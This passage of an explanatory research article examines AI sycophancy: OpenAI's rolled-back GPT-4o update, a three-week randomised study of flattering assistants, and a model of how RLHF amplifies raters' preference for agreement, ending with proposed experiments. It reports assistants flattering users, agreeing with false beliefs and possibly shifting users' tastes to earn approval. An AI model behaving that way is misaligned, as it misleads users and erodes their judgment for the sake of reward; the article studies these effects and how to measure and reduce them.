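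The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed memory and how recent the model's information was. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the problem.

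Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could block a release, and it gave more weight to the users' positive response. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

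The trial also measured approval, including ratings and usage patterns, so it shared a weakness with the new reward. A company that chooses between versions by how often people come back may favour one that makes people more dependent, even if the training of each version keeps that incentive hidden.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials go well. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That could penalise flattery that users later regret, but as Bob's case shows, it could also reward an assistant for changing what satisfies them.

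OpenAI's account supports the claim that user feedback contributed to the flattery. It doesn't isolate the effect of that feedback, because OpenAI released several changes together, and it gives no evidence that the model had learned to change users' preferences.

### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether flattery changes real users, which is a separate question from whether training produces it. In this randomised study of 1,364 US adults, participants in three groups each had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal problems in which uncritical support could do harm. One group's assistant affirmed their views, another's was impartial and the third's challenged them. A fourth group had no assistant. All three assistants used the same GPT-4o model,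 and the researchers set their styles mainly through instructions.

Compared with the impartial assistant, the flattering one had small effects. Participants' satisfaction with their real-world social interactions was 5.51 on a seven-point scale in the flattering group and 5.70 in the impartial group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. People in both groups preferred advice from friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker in the flattering group (0.19 standard deviations). The flattering assistant had no detectable effect on time spent with others, intellectual humility or how well participants felt other people understood them.

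The difference in advice-seeking appeared early and persisted, with little sign that it grew with use. But participants' ratings of how understood they felt rose over time, and rose faster among those using the flattering assistant. The assistants kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the increase probably reflects a change in the users. Part of it may be familiarity, since ratings also rose with the impartial assistant. If developers had trained on these ratings, the same kind of reply would have received more reward in the third week than in the first.

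In a separate study, 500 people had a short conversation with each type of assistant and chose which one they wanted to continue with. The flattering assistant was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose an assistant's style is unlikely to solve the problem.

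### Flattery without influence

The choice study also supports a simpler explanation of sycophancy. People may already like agreement, in which case the model only has to learn that preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters in existing preference data were more likely to choose replies that matched a user's views.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can turn such a preference into a much stronger tendency. In the paper's idealised model, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

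Suppose a user states a false belief and the model has two possible replies, one that agrees and one that corrects the user. It initially agrees 20 per cent of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time. The score gap is ln 1.5, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β:

| Strength of training (β) | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
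| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

The raters' taste stays the same throughout, and no reply changes anyone's mind.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how existing reward models score such replies. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on about 30 to 40 per cent of questions. They then drew several replies from a language model and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more replies made the chosen reply more likely to agree with the user on those questions, and more likely to correct the user on the rest. Stronger training therefore amplifies the raters' preference for agreement on the minority of questions where it exists.

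Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with a false belief, though they did not test their version of the penalty in training. In the two-reply example, a penalty of ln 1.5 would keep agreement at 20 per cent. Developers would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, and the model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

Existing taste is enough to explain the therapy and politics results, and it could also explain the GPT-4o update. It doesn't explain approval that depends on a false belief, as in the booking task. Both explanations can be true if existing taste leads to flattery at first and repeated exposure then strengthens that taste.

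### Separating taste from influence

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also judge the replies, because those people are more likely to hold the mistaken beliefs in the prompts. Nobody appears to have tested this as of October 2026. A positive result would show that it matters who judges, but it would not rule out the possibility that the conversation had also strengthened the user's belief. To rule that out, researchers would need to record each person's views before the conversation and compare people who started with the same belief.

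A direct test of whether flattery changes people's taste would randomly assign them a flattering or an impartial assistant for several weeks, then ask everyone to rate the same new set of replies. The two groups should give similar ratings if taste is fixed, so higher ratings for flattery from the first group would show that exposure had changed their taste. Ibrahim and colleagues' study is close to this test, but participants rated only their own assistant. The question about seeking advice also referred to that assistant, so the answers could show that people liked the flattering assistant better without any change in taste.

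Researchers could estimate how much of users' approval depends on false beliefs by asking for a rating, revealing the facts the assistant had hidden or got wrong, and seeing how far the rating falls when they ask again.

Developers could test whether an assistant's influence on users makes training worse by training two copies on the same conversations. One copy would learn from regular users' ratings of the replies, and the other from the ratings of similar people who had never used an assistant. If both copies became equally sycophantic, people's existing tastes would be enough to explain it. If the copy trained on regular users' ratings became more sycophantic, a penalty based on newcomers' tastes would be too small, and developers would have to keep measuring how their assistants change the people who rate them.
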